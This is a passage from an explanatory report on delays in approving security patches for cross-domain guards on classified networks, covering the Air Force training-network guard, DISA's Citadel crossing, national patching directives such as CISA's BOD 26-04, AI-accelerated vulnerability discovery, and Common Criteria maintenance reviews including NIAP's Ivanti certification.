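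Mannix's main remedy is a permanent fast track, modelled on the one that the International Organization for Standardization uses for technical standards. The comparison isn't very convincing, because experts can correct a standard later, and a badly written one doesn't usually expose secrets to a foreign state. The proposal is aimed at emerging technology, where testers have the least experience and unknown flaws are most likely. The 24-to-48-hour route for urgent needs already covers some emergencies, though Mannix rightly points out that it is an exception and doesn't speed up ordinary approvals.

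The case for a fast track is much stronger for small security fixes to products that a laboratory has already tested than for new products, because delaying a fix leaves a known vulnerability in a guard that is already connected to secret networks. Delaying a new product mostly means forgoing convenience or military advantage, and the old arrangements can often continue in the meantime. The severity of a possible breach is the best argument for testing new products slowly, but it is also a reason to repair installed ones quickly. It does not justify time lost waiting for funds or for the next board meeting.

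A fast approval route for patches would need safeguards, because an attacker might use it. Adam lists supply-chain attacks among the main threats to cross-domain solutions. An attacker who broke into a developer's systems could disguise a malicious change as an urgent repair, and officials in a hurry might approve it for every site that runs the product. A reviewer would at least need to compare the old and new code and confirm that the patch did only what the developer described. This might take a day for a ten-line patch, but an operating-system update can change thousands of files, and the developer may not have written any of them.

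## One authorization shared by many users: a training network and a software transfer service

Governments can also save time by reviewing fewer crossings. If many users share one crossing, officials can approve it once for all of them. If only the data passing through it changes, they may not need to review it again for some time. The US Air Force tried this on its pilot-training network. DISA, the military's network agency, now does something similar to move software onto secret systems.

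### Two years to approve five training sites

Air Force crews at different bases train together in linked simulators over a network that the contractor Northrop Grumman operates. For years, everyone in an exercise had to work at the same security level. That kept some crews apart, because a simulator reproduces its aircraft's classified capabilities and not every crew may see them. *Cross Domain Solution Challenges Transitioning From Concept to Operations* (Djahandari, Archer and Danner, 2009) describes how the contractor installed guards at the more sensitive sites so that these crews could train together.

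Simulators exchange short standard messages, such as reports of an aircraft's position or a missile launch. Each guard applies a rule set to these messages, and operators in Orlando control the guards remotely. *Cross Domain Rule Set Verification Tools and Process Improvements* (McElveen, Liedy and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a rule that changes a launch message so that one type of aircraft appears to be another. A typical rule set allows about ten types of message from the high side and blocks everything else.

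Danner, Multeri and Morton (2010) report in *Cross Domain Solution Configuration Management in the Simulation Training Environment* that certification work began in 2006. By early 2009, after two years of fielding and testing, the contractor had approval to run the guard at five sites with three rule sets. The two years included installation but not the earlier research. With that research, the total was about eight years.

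Each rule set began with a working group of pilots, simulator builders and security staff, who wrote down in plain English what the guard had to protect. The Air Force's approving official had to accept this plan before programmers turned it into code. Testing then had four phases:

1. Engineers checked the guard's configuration and functions in an unclassified laboratory.
2. They loaded the classified rules on standalone equipment and replayed recorded exercises through it.
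3. Two real sites ran live exercises at the same security level, with one pretending to be the low side. A mistake in the rules would therefore not expose secrets to anyone without clearance.
4. A real low-side site took its place.

The third and fourth phases each needed the official's permission and at least three exercises, with scenarios that used every rule.

After the first site passed, the team requested type accreditation, a single approval that covers repeated installations of the same design. The approval covered the hardware and software but not the rule sets, which the official still approved one at a time. A new site using an approved rule set avoided much of the first site's testing, needing only a configuration test and one phase-three exercise before the team could ask to begin phase four.

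Many of the difficulties were organizational. At first, nobody had an established way to write a rule set and get everyone to agree to it, and the right experts were often missing from meetings. For a time, security rules barred the team from disclosing which sites were getting guards, which complicated everything from purchasing to training. Exercises for real crews took priority over tests, and August and September were especially busy because units were trying to finish training before the fiscal year ended. The team learned to avoid testing in September and to test one rule set while waiting for permission to test another.

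The first rules were also too strict. Low-side crews reported that the guard blocked information they needed, even though security did not require it. The team responded by inviting low-side operators with high-side clearance to the working groups.

The team did speed up part of the testing. A 90-minute exercise could produce more than four gigabytes of logs, and staff spent many hours sorting them in Excel to check that the guard had treated each message correctly. McElveen and colleagues describe a tool that predicted how many messages the guard should pass, alter or block, then compared the prediction with the result. The team checked the tool against the manual method before relying on it. The tool saved time without removing a test, so it is a safer way to shorten a review than lowering the standard.

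### Simulators that changed faster than the board could meet

Once the guard was running, the simulators on the high side kept changing because they had to match the real aircraft. Each change had to go to a review board, which sorted it into one of four levels.

| Level | What changes | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| I | Something serious enough to require changes to the guard or new rule sets | Re-accreditation of the guard system |
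| II | The rules, or software that affects them | Recertification of the rules |
| III | A new software release with no security impact | Whatever testing the board orders |
| IV | Equipment or software that doesn't affect the information crossing the guard | Approval, but no testing |

A site that installed a change at any of the first three levels had to stop cross-domain training with the new software until the board approved the change. This applied even to level III changes, which by definition had no security impact. The site could still train alone or with others at its own security level. It could also keep the old software on separate drives and swap them in for cross-domain exercises, but its crews would then practise on an outdated simulator.

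The rule makes sense given how the guard works. When the guard disguises one aircraft as another, it relies on the simulator to describe both in the expected way, so the simulator's maker had to certify how the simulator modelled them. If an update put a classified fuel reading into a field that the guard normally passes unchanged, the guard would release the reading even though the message was of a permitted type and the guard was working as approved.

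The board received more requests than anyone had expected and couldn't keep up. It had planned to meet monthly but couldn't get the right people together that often, and some members had no access to the networks that carried the classified details. Danner and colleagues, who included an Air Force engineer as well as contractors, concede that the process may have been too strict with changes that didn't affect security. The board added level IV for the simplest changes, and the approving official was considering whether to delegate such decisions. There are no published figures for how long a typical change waited.

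*Distributed Mission Operations Cross Domain Solution Remote Management in Practice* (Danner, 2011) describes three versions of the guard itself in about five years. The supplier of the first version's operating system announced that it would end support for that system. Another supplier planned an upgrade that would have restricted future rules, and a new, more complex simulator needed more than the first version could offer. For the second version, the team chose guard software that another government organization had already accredited.

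Even so, the network grew to eighteen site accreditations by 2011, when the Air Force ran 2,251 distributed training events. Chapman and Valle (2012), in *Training Credibility in Cross Domain Events*, report that most of these events crossed security levels, yet the Air Force had needed fewer than a dozen rule sets in a decade. The network is still in use. ExecutiveBiz's *Northrop Grumman’s Distributed Mission Operations Network Aids USAF Large-Force Virtual Training* describes a four-day exercise with 196 people at 44 sites, but does not specify how much of the exercise's traffic went through guards.

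### DISA's route for software onto secret systems

DISA's Citadel is a software factory, the US military's term for a shared set of tools for writing, testing and storing code. It operates at two Defense Department cloud security levels, Impact Level 5 for sensitive unclassified work and Impact Level 6 for classified work up to secret. AFCEA's *Making DevSecOps More Available* reports that Citadel had full authority to operate at both levels and that DISA had recently chosen it as its agency-wide software factory.

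On 24 June 2025, Mohseni announced that DISA had approval to use Amazon Web Services' cross-domain solution between Citadel's unclassified and classified sides. Developers can use it instead of carrying discs by hand. The announcement doesn't include the dates of DISA's application or the approval, so the length of the process is unknown. It is also unclear whether anything may be moved from the classified side to the unclassified side, since the announcement refers only to transfers "between" the two. DISA doesn't appear to have published figures since then on how many teams use the service or how often it fails.

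The Amazon product is probably Diode or a successor to it. AWS (2020), a technical paper from Amazon's cloud business, describes Diode as a service for moving data into Amazon's classified cloud regions. Diode accepts several file types and can carry compiled code for automated software pipelines. At the time, it existed only to support the US government, and companies could use it to send the government data or services but not for their own purposes. Amazon now labels the paper historical, so the details may have changed.

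Under DoD (2015), the instruction on cross-domain policy, a shared cross-domain connection needs its own authorization and a departmental risk decision, just as a local one does. DISA also grants cloud companies a provisional authorization, which AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* describes as reusable. A new customer can therefore rely on much work that others have already done.

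Customers still have some paperwork. For Citadel, Mohseni directs interested teams to a questionnaire but does not describe the steps that follow. The Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) is clearer about the process for cloud crossings. A unit must send a request to the Army's cloud agency on the correct template, and a governance committee decides whether to approve it. Only that agency may rely on another organization's approval of a cloud crossing. A unit that wants a different service needs a waiver from the Army's chief information officer, and its network can lose its authorization immediately if the unit uses that service without permission. An Army team that wanted to use Citadel's crossing would presumably need such a waiver or the cloud agency's help.

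The Army adopted this policy partly because its existing processes had slowed the approval and delivery of crossings. A central agency should make repeated technical reviews unnecessary, but its committee could add another wait, as the training network's board did.

### Changing the crossing or changing what crosses it

A team that releases software every day can send each release through Citadel as another file. As long as the file type, direction and rules stay the same, officials shouldn't have to approve the crossing again for each release. This is the arrangement's main attraction for teams whose software changes quickly.

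A shared authorization works better for software going up to a secret network than for simulator messages coming down from one. When data moves up, the main risk is that a malicious file will do damage on the secret network. Checking the file's type and scanning it for known threats doesn't require knowledge of any secrets. If the link is truly one-way, even a file that gets past these checks can't send secrets back through it. A guard that releases data downward needs rules that account for what each message might reveal, and an update to the sending system can make those rules wrong.

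The advantage disappears when a team needs something the crossing wasn't approved to carry. If developers switch to a new package format, a properly designed crossing will reject files it doesn't recognize. Adding a filter for the new format changes the crossing and sends it back to the laboratory. A new protocol causes a similar problem. The training network's testers, for example, checked that the guard blocked everything except simulation traffic.

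Changing the direction of transfer is harder still. Developers who send software up to a secret network will eventually want its error logs back to fix bugs. Those logs might contain secret file names or fragments of the data the program was handling when it crashed. The existing approval for sending software up is very little evidence of whether sending logs down is safe. AWS itself warns that once a crossing is authorized, even its message rules can be difficult to change without affecting the approval.

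Software that goes through an approved crossing still needs its own approval. A new release might reach the secret side in minutes and then wait for permission to run there. At a conference that AFCEA covered, a DISA security manager complained that every change required a change request and more paperwork, and that the department had no standard for which source code changes needed a request. Another DISA engineer cited a Carnegie Mellon University study that found managers felt obliged to check every release personally. The engineer wanted them to approve the process that produces the releases instead.

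That would be much faster, but it would carry the same supply-chain risk as a fast route for patches. Compiled code is hard to inspect, so the crossing could deliver an attacker's code to the secret network even while working exactly as officials had approved.

Gunderson and Minton go further in *Open Standard, “Type Certified”, Virtual, Real-time, Cross Domain Services*. They would have officials accredit a type of architecture rather than a specific piece of code. This might suit the applications at either end, but it is a weak basis for trusting the guard. The flaws in Trusted Solaris that let attackers take over the machine were mistakes in particular code, and a review of the architecture probably wouldn't have found them.

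### Who updates a shared crossing, and what happens when it fails

Amazon has to update Diode because its customers don't maintain it. It is much less clear who reviews the updates. The Department of Defense's rule against unapproved changes has no obvious exception for cloud services, but Amazon doesn't explain in its paper how it submits patches, how long officials take to approve them or whether customers hear about them. Customers therefore can't work out the recertification lag and have to trust that Amazon and the government are handling it.

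Installing a fix should be much quicker. Amazon can install an approved patch without waiting for each customer to do it. On the training network, staff in Orlando could maintain the guards' software remotely instead of visiting every site. But after installing a supplier's patch, the team still had to repeat configuration and functional tests, and sometimes tests of the whole system.

Central control also makes a mistake more serious. The security rules for the training network discouraged remote administration of guards, and the usual objection was that it gave attackers another channel. Danner, who managed the work for Northrop Grumman, argues that remote administration made the guards safer, because the team used a separate encrypted link and staff at the training sites couldn't log in. It probably did reduce local tampering and errors, but an attacker who took over the Orlando system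 might have been able to change the rules on every guard it managed.

An outage would spread the same way. Without Orlando, the simulators could still run locally, but exercises across security levels would probably stop everywhere. If Citadel's crossing failed, every team that relied on it would have to wait or go back to discs, if they still had the equipment and permission to use it. The Army prohibits alternatives without a waiver, so an Army unit would need one to keep a second cloud crossing in reserve.

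Sharing can also make a crossing harder to improve. One customer's request for a new file type could mean retesting a service that hundreds of others are happy with, so its operator has a reason to refuse. Danner and colleagues describe an earlier guard for communications between the Air Force and NASA's space shuttle programme. Its owners hadn't budgeted properly for keeping it certified, and its maintainers had to choose between an expensive reaccreditation and leaving the guard as it was. A shared service can split the cost of reaccreditation among more customers, but more customers also have to accept the disruption.

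## Orders to patch within days and rules against patching without approval

Operators of cross-domain guards need permission to install a patch. For most other government systems, security agencies want patches installed within days, and they worry that AI is helping attackers move faster. New Zealand's and Australia's manuals require both prior approval and fast patching.

### Two days, except for the most trusted products

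New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), publishes an information security manual for the rest of the government. The chapter *Product Patching and Updating* (2025) requires agencies to install critical patches on Confidential, Secret and Top Secret systems "as soon as possible and within two (2) days" of release. For other systems, it only recommends the two-day deadline. Two controls later, it says that agencies "MUST NOT patch high assurance products" unless GCSB has approved the patch.

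High-assurance products are those that a government has evaluated especially thoroughly because they protect highly classified information. The chapter names only one kind, high-assurance encryption equipment, which it adds to the ban, but a guard on a secret network would probably also qualify.

GCSB gives two reasons for the exception: how an attacker might get in and the value of the information at stake. It adds that the assurance from an evaluation relates to the date of the results. When a supplier releases a patch for one of these products, GCSB assesses it and may change its advice on how to use the product. But a known flaw does more harm where the information is valuable, which is a reason to patch quickly. The exception makes sense only if a bad patch is more dangerous than the flaw it repairs, and GCSB doesn't argue that it is.

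GCSB also sets no deadline for its own assessment. If a supplier releases a critical patch on Monday and GCSB is still assessing it on Thursday, an agency with a secret network can't obey both controls. The ban is more specific, so agencies presumably follow it and wait.

Australia has an equivalent. Under control ISM-0300 in the June 2026 edition of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) *Information security manual* (2026), agencies may patch high-assurance equipment on Secret and Top Secret systems "only when approved by ASD", using the methods and timeframes that ASD prescribes. The manual also sets a 48-hour limit for patching online services and internet-facing servers when the vendor rates a flaw as critical or a working exploit (a method or program that takes advantage of the flaw) exists. At the strictest of ASD's three maturity levels, this limit also applies to servers that don't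 face the internet, and to drivers and firmware.

The Australian version has one advantage, which is that the directorate can set a deadline for installing an approved patch. This limits the installation part of the exposure window but not the recertification lag, because the directorate has no deadline for its own approval either. The rule seems settled, since the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) lists more than forty new controls, several of them for AI agents, but does not change ISM-0300.

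### The US directive of June 2026

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets mandatory patching rules for US civilian agencies. On 10 June 2026 it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. A 2021 directive gave agencies the same two weeks to patch nearly every recent flaw that attackers were known to be using, according to Tenable, which sells software for finding unpatched machines.

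As CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains, the new time limit depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have already exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people applying the directive, lists all sixteen combinations of answers, which reduce to four groups.

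| Answers | Time limit |
|---|---|
| At least three of: publicly reachable, already exploited, automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders if attackers have already exploited the flaw and it gives total control |
| Already exploited, with at most one other risk factor; or publicly reachable and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Publicly reachable only; automatable only; or automatable and giving total control | 60 days |
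| Total control only, or none of the four | The next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

Tenable reports that when CISA tried the scheme at one large civilian agency, only 1% of the flaws it counted needed fixing within three days, and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The directive therefore shortens the deadline for a small number of repairs and relaxes it for the rest.

Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August 2026 and must start meeting the time limits by 7 December, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. It's too early to know how many will meet the December deadline.

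FedRAMP responded to the directive by moving the compulsory start date of its own patching rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. From March 2027 it will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow them, so a cloud provider can lose its approval by patching too slowly. The operator of a guard has the opposite problem, since it can lose approval by patching too soon.

CISA's directive excludes "national security systems", a legal category that includes systems handling classified information and certain other systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies run. A guard attached to SIPRnet is therefore exempt from the three-day limit, but its operator still needs approval for each patch.

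### What the directive would require of a guard

The time limits are still a useful measure of how long a guard's patch can reasonably wait. A guard between two government networks usually isn't publicly reachable. Suppose its operating system has a flaw that gives an attacker total control through an attack that can be fully automated. CISA's limit would be 60 days while nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. Once CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, the limit would drop to three days, even though the guard still isn't publicly reachable.

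An approval process that takes a month could meet the first limit, but it could meet the second only if reviewers had started as soon as the patch came out, so reviewers can't safely wait for news of an attack before prioritizing a patch. A full laboratory assessment, which takes six to nine months by Owl's estimate, would miss both limits, but a change review might meet the 60-day limit.

CISA's last category, which leaves a flaw until "the next upgrade", also works badly for guards. An ordinary office server may get a major upgrade every year or two, which is a tolerable wait for a minor flaw. A guard's next major upgrade could be several years away, because the upgrade may need a new certificate.

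### How fast attackers move

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCSB, warns in *Frontier AI* that AI is "collapsing exploit timelines from days to hours". The Australian government has given its agencies nearly the same warning, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. *CISA Mandates Change for Structured, Prioritized Updates and Vulnerability Management* (2026), an article by the security company Bitdefender, also describes exploit timelines falling from a few days to a few hours.

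The New Zealand centre illustrates its claim with a chart that runs from "N-days" to "N-hours" but has no numbers, and Bitdefender gives no data. CISA is more cautious and writes only that AI "may further narrow" the time defenders have. It is believable that this time is shrinking, but a site can't use these warnings to estimate how likely an attack is in the first week after a patch.

The warnings also mix up different intervals. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian incident-response organization, passes on reports that AI models have found flaws and worked out how to exploit them within hours. That interval starts when the search for a flaw begins. For a site waiting for approval, the more important interval starts when the supplier publishes the patch, because attackers can then compare the old code with the new to see what was repaired. Most users can protect themselves by installing the patch,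 but a site with a certified guard has to keep running the old code until the patched version is recertified, even though the patch has in effect revealed the flaw.

### More flaws to fix

AI also increases the number of patches. When CISA released its directive, it cited AI's effect on how many flaws people are finding, according to *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an Inside Privacy article by lawyers at Covington. iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) noted that in June 2026 Apple was releasing updates early because of concerns about AI. Early releases are good for most customers, but they make it harder for a testing laboratory to plan its work.

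*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes tests that the AI company Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. An unnamed official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had earlier made a stronger claim, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, which he attributed to the head of the NSA. The NSA declined to comment.

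The official's version is the safer one to rely on, but it still undercuts the assumption that years of testing had left these systems with few flaws. It isn't public whether any of the flaws were in a cross-domain product, how much access the model had at the start, or whether patches already existed and were waiting for approval. Attackers may not need Mythos to find such flaws. According to a fuller Associated Press version of the story, more than 100 security experts told the US government that Anthropic's models were good at this work but "not uniquely good".

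More patches can lengthen the wait even if each review takes no longer than before. Suppose a laboratory can review ten patches a month and twelve arrive. The backlog grows by two a month and reaches 24 after a year, so a new patch then waits almost two and a half months for review. Developers could reduce the number of reviews by combining several fixes in one quarterly release, but a fix that is ready the day after one release would wait nearly three months for the next.

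Laboratories could instead sort patches as CISA does and review the few urgent ones first. They could also use AI themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate has recommended it for vulnerability assessments and penetration tests since June 2026, and it could shorten the technical part of a review.

### Why waiting can be safer

A patch is new code and can fail. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology outages hit several large organizations, including the NSA. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching, the Associated Press reported that month in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Organizations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found. The government and the affected companies saw no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages.

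The NSA writes the requirements for cross-domain solutions and presumably has better engineers than most agencies that use them. If its own patching can go wrong, so can a small military unit's. But an approval process might not have prevented the outage, because a laboratory tests a patch on its own equipment and may miss a problem that depends on the rest of an agency's network. Installing the patch on a few machines first might have caught the fault with much less delay.

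A faulty patch can also make a guard leak secrets, which is worse than an outage. For example, a patch to the image filter might stop a crash but also make the guard skip the step that removes hidden location data. Pictures would still arrive on the low side, now with the coordinates of a secret site attached, and the operators might not notice for months. When a patch breaks an ordinary server, users usually complain within minutes, and the administrator can restore the old version. Restoring a guard's old version would not recover secrets that had already reached a foreign network. This risk is a much better argument for testing a guard's patches than the one GCSB gives.

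A two-day rule carries the same supply-chain risk as a fast approval route, since a patch with planted code would spread before many people had examined it. Waiting helps only if somebody examines the patch in the meantime. In September 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate began recommending reproducible builds, which let an outsider compile the published source code and check that the result matches the supplier's release. This can expose code that an attacker added during the build, but a person or a capable program still has to read the source changes to find malicious code there.

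Even a short delay has some value, because other customers install the patch first and discover its faults. But most of the obvious faults will probably appear within a week or two. Waiting another five months adds little unless testers use the time to check functions that only the guard has, such as removing that location data.

### How much isolation helps

Another argument for waiting is that attackers can't easily reach a guard on a closed network. CISA partly accepts this. Under its scheme, taking a machine off the public network can extend the deadline for patching an unexploited flaw from three days to 60. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that the move gives 76.7% of flaws a longer deadline. In CERT/CC's list of combinations, every unexploited flaw gets more time, which suggests a higher share.

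But when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, can automate the attack and can gain total control, CISA sets a three-day limit whether or not the system is isolated. CISA apparently doesn't trust a closed network to keep out an attack already in use elsewhere. Isolation protects a guard even less, because an attack can arrive in one of the messages the guard has to inspect.

Bitdefender also criticizes CISA for ranking flaws one at a time under the directive, since attackers often combine several. In an August 2026 example from ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance website, CISA's scheme allowed two weeks to fix a 2015 flaw in libuser, a Linux component for managing user accounts, because an attacker must already be on the machine to use it. On a guard, an attacker could gain that access with a malicious image that exploits the filter, then use a flaw like the one in libuser to take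 control of the whole machine. Reviewers who judged the two flaws separately might decide that neither was urgent.

The libuser flaw, which was eleven years old when it received that deadline, also shows the risk of freezing a configuration. A site that had left it unpatched because nobody was exploiting it would have had two weeks to deal with it in 2026, possibly on an operating system that its supplier no longer maintained.

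### A test case from Trusted Solaris

The best test of the case for faster patching would be a record of a known flaw in a guard, with the dates when its patch was released, approved and installed. No such record appears to be public for a recent product. The closest substitute comes from Trusted Solaris 8, the operating system that the Roosevelt's guard ran on.

Sun's 2/04 edition, named after February 2004, was certified in March 2006. A customer who ran only the evaluated configuration therefore waited about 25 months for the edition's fixes, including fixes for flaws that gave an attacker full control. The wait was longer for any fixes that Sun had already issued as separate patches. The British certifiers accounted for at most about five of the 25 months.

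CISA's rules didn't exist then, but they would have allowed 60 days to patch a machine off the public network if an attacker could have automated one of those attacks. The actual wait was more than twelve times as long. If no attacker could have automated the attack or had used it, the rules would have allowed the delay, because the repair could have waited for the next major upgrade.

This case doesn't settle the argument, because there is no public evidence that anyone attacked a guard through these flaws. But it undermines the idea that customers waited so long because of careful testing. Even if the certifiers had done all their work in a single day, the wait would still have been about 20 months. A deadline for the reviewers alone would have left most of the exposure window in place.

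### What a site can do in the meantime

When an agency can't patch a flaw, GCSB recommends turning off the affected function, filtering the input that triggers the flaw, limiting what a successful attacker could do next, or watching for signs of an attack. GCSB also suggests switching to a vendor that responds faster, but that won't help if the patch is waiting for GCSB's own approval.

Some of these measures suit guards well. If the flaw is in the code that reads images, the site can block images and still let text through. The site temporarily loses image transfer but doesn't have to trust any new code. But turning off a function also changes the guard's settings, and in the United States a site needs approval to change a guard in operation. A site waiting for a patch could therefore also have to wait for approval to turn off the vulnerable function.

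Officials could avoid this by approving certain restrictions in advance, when they first accredit the guard. A rule that only blocks more traffic is very unlikely to release a secret. It could still do harm, for example by stopping a warning that a pilot needs, so the site's commander would have to agree beforehand which kinds of message the site could do without. FedRAMP gives cloud providers similar flexibility. If they reduce the danger until an attacker can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw over the internet, they don't have to finish the repair within the time limit.

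A late patch may not end the problem, because an attacker may have got in before it arrived. For the most dangerous flaws, CISA requires agencies to look for an intruder as well as install the repair. According to Inside Privacy, CISA asks in its guidance for a report within 72 hours of a flaw entering the catalogue. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends frequent checks for as long as a working exploit exists and the flaw remains open. These checks are more important for a guard than for most machines, since its flaws may stay open for months. The site doesn't have to change the evaluated configuration if it can check from outside the guard, for instance by comparing what went in with what came out.

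## How wider certification schemes handle patches

Very little is public about how long a guard's patches wait for approval. Two larger US schemes publish more. One certifies commercial security products such as firewalls and operating systems, and the other certifies the encryption components inside them. Both approve one fixed version at a time, so they have the same trouble with patches as guard certification does.

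### One change review, from patch to approval

The first scheme uses the Common Criteria, the international standard under which Britain certified Trusted Solaris. In the United States, the NSA-managed National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) oversees the evaluations. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) explains the process. A vendor picks one of nine commercial laboratories, which tests the product against a protection profile, the standard set of requirements for its type. NIAP checks the laboratory's report and adds the product to a public list. Agencies must buy commercial security products for national security systems from this list. Some guards have also gone through Common Criteria evaluation, according to Loughry.

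When a certified product changes, the developer can ask for maintenance, the Common Criteria's name for a change review. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets the minimum rules that participating countries share. The developer writes an impact analysis that describes each change and argues that it is minor. If the national scheme agrees, it extends the certificate to the new version. A major change needs re-evaluation, although testers can reuse earlier results that still apply.

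Impact analyses are usually confidential, but the developer's reasoning is public in CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0* (2025). (CCEVS is the evaluation scheme that NIAP runs.) CertAgent/Dhuma issues and checks digital credentials, which people and computers use to prove their identity. The move from patch level 0.3 to 0.4 included two new conveniences and four repairs:

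- Administrators could now delete a credential request they had made by mistake.
- Customers who turned off a setting required for the certified mode could accept requests signed with an older algorithm.
- On busy Linux systems, the product had occasionally put wrong dates in credentials.
- Some web pages hadn't filtered what users typed, so an attacker might have planted a script that would run in another user's browser.
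- A request without a name could shut down the product if it was running outside its certified mode with an Oracle database.
- The background colour of a banner hadn't met an accessibility standard.

The company ran the tests itself, and all of them passed. For the date error, it sent more than a million requests through each of four routes and checked the results. It also fed a malicious script to every affected web page and reran tests for thirteen other security requirements.

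The release notes are dated 3 January 2025, the impact analysis 7 March and the approval 10 March. If the repairs were ready when the company dated the release notes, the recertification lag was 66 days. Only the last three days, which included a weekend, came after the impact analysis. NIAP may have seen earlier drafts, so its review could have taken longer than three days. Still, most of the delay probably came before the formal decision, as it did with Sun's 2/04 edition.

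The company rated the web-page repair minor because it didn't change any security function that the evaluation covered. The protection profile had no test for it either. The rating therefore reflects how far a change is from the tested claims and is a poor guide to how dangerous the flaw was. This lets a security fix through quickly, but a fix for a real weakness can also get approval without independent testing.

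The company also kept an old version of the product's web server, Apache Tomcat, despite finding four published flaws that affected it. It argued that the flaws didn't matter because the product didn't use the features concerned. A guard developer who has removed a faulty driver can make the same argument. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on customers leaving the relevant settings alone.

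### Known flaws in certified products

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, tried to measure how many certified products have known flaws. They collected the records of 5,356 active and archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software matched product names and versions against the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 products and judged 89% of them correct.

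The software linked 362 certificates, about 7%, to at least one known flaw. The true share is probably higher, because the software found matching database entries for only 684 products. More than half of those products had a known flaw, but the share among all certified products is probably lower, since products with no known flaws are less likely to have an entry.

About 59% of the flaws became public after certification, so the evaluators could not have looked them up. The other 41% may overstate how many the evaluators missed. The software ignored the last part of a version number, so it assumed that version 5.1.2 had the same flaws as version 5.1, though the developer may well have released 5.1.2 to fix them. The researchers also didn't test whether an attacker could use each flaw in the evaluated configuration.

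Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a flaw had come to light since certification. One update apparently left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to ensure it stayed switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several dismissed flaws as outside the scope of the evaluation, for reasons given only in confidential impact analyses. The study doesn't show how common these practices are, but a maintained certificate doesn't prove that every known flaw has been fixed.

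*SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's analysis of how Common Criteria evaluations go wrong, shows that users of certified products, like guard operators, must choose between installing a patch and keeping the certified version.

### Flaws that appear before the evaluation ends

A product can also go out of date during its first evaluation. The inspector general's advisory describes how NIAP certified two products from the software company Ivanti while attackers were exploiting flaws in them. Connect Secure gives staff remote access to a network, and Policy Secure controls which users and devices can join one.

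| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 October 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for flaws in the two products |
| 15 December 2023 | The laboratory completes its evaluation reports |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two serious flaws |
| 19 and 29 January | CISA and then the NSA issue emergency directives |
| 31 January to 8 February | Ivanti discloses three more flaws |
| 6 February | The laboratory searches again and does limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed |
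| 8 and 14 February | Ivanti releases replacement patches because the attacks are continuing |
| 23 February | NIAP certifies both products |

NIAP officials told the inspector general that they had relied on the laboratory's report that Ivanti had patched the flaws. They hadn't known about the fifth flaw or the replacement patches, and their procedures didn't require them to check for either.

The laboratory hadn't tested the remote-access function of Connect Secure either, although that was the product's main purpose. Ivanti had chosen to have it evaluated as a general network device, and buyers couldn't easily tell this from NIAP's list.

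The DoD Office of Inspector General warned NIAP in May 2024, but both products were still on the list fourteen months later, at the end of July 2025. NSA officials said NIAP had no policy for removing them, but the inspector general's office pointed to an existing procedure that allowed NIAP's director to withdraw a certificate. It is hard to think of a good reason for such a long delay in withdrawing an approval, even though there are good reasons for the approval itself to take months.

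The advisory, published in September 2025, made six recommendations:

- Search for new flaws after the laboratory's last search, and return the product for more testing if one appears. NIAP agreed to do this by the end of September 2025.
- Check whether any law or directive already bans the product. NIAP agreed to start immediately.
- Show on the public list which functions the laboratory tested and which it didn't. NIAP promised this by February 2026.
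- Remove the Ivanti products immediately. This was unresolved.
- Create a way to suspend or remove products quickly. NIAP had already done so in July 2025.
- Publish each removal and the reason for it. NIAP agreed to do this by the end of August 2025.

The unresolved item concerned what counts as the same product. NIAP had removed from its list the versions it certified in February 2024 but kept newer versions it certified in June 2025. The inspector general wanted the newer versions removed too. NIAP's decision had some merit, because a certificate covers one version and the newer versions may have fixed the flaws. But the NSA's directive was still in force in August 2025, so a buyer could have picked a listed product without realizing that the directive might rule it out.

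The first recommendation could create a new problem if NIAP followed it strictly. If people find flaws faster than the laboratory can retest, the product may never leave the laboratory. NIAP had revised its rules in May 2025 in a way that partly avoids this, according to the testing laboratory atsec in atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*. The laboratory must search for flaws again no more than 30 days before the product joins the list, but in general only a "crucial" flaw blocks the listing. A crucial flaw is in a component that the evaluated configuration uses, an attacker can exploit it remotely, and it does at least one of the following:

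- weakens the encryption
- reveals keys or passwords
- lets an attacker bypass a login or gain extra privileges
- lets an attacker run code

Before May 2025, any security-relevant flaw could block a listing, and NIAP can still demand that lesser flaws be fixed. If the developer can't fix a crucial flaw in time, the laboratory submits a plan with a deadline, tests the fix when it is ready and puts the product through maintenance. This seems to let NIAP certify a version with a serious known flaw, as long as there is an agreed date for the fix.

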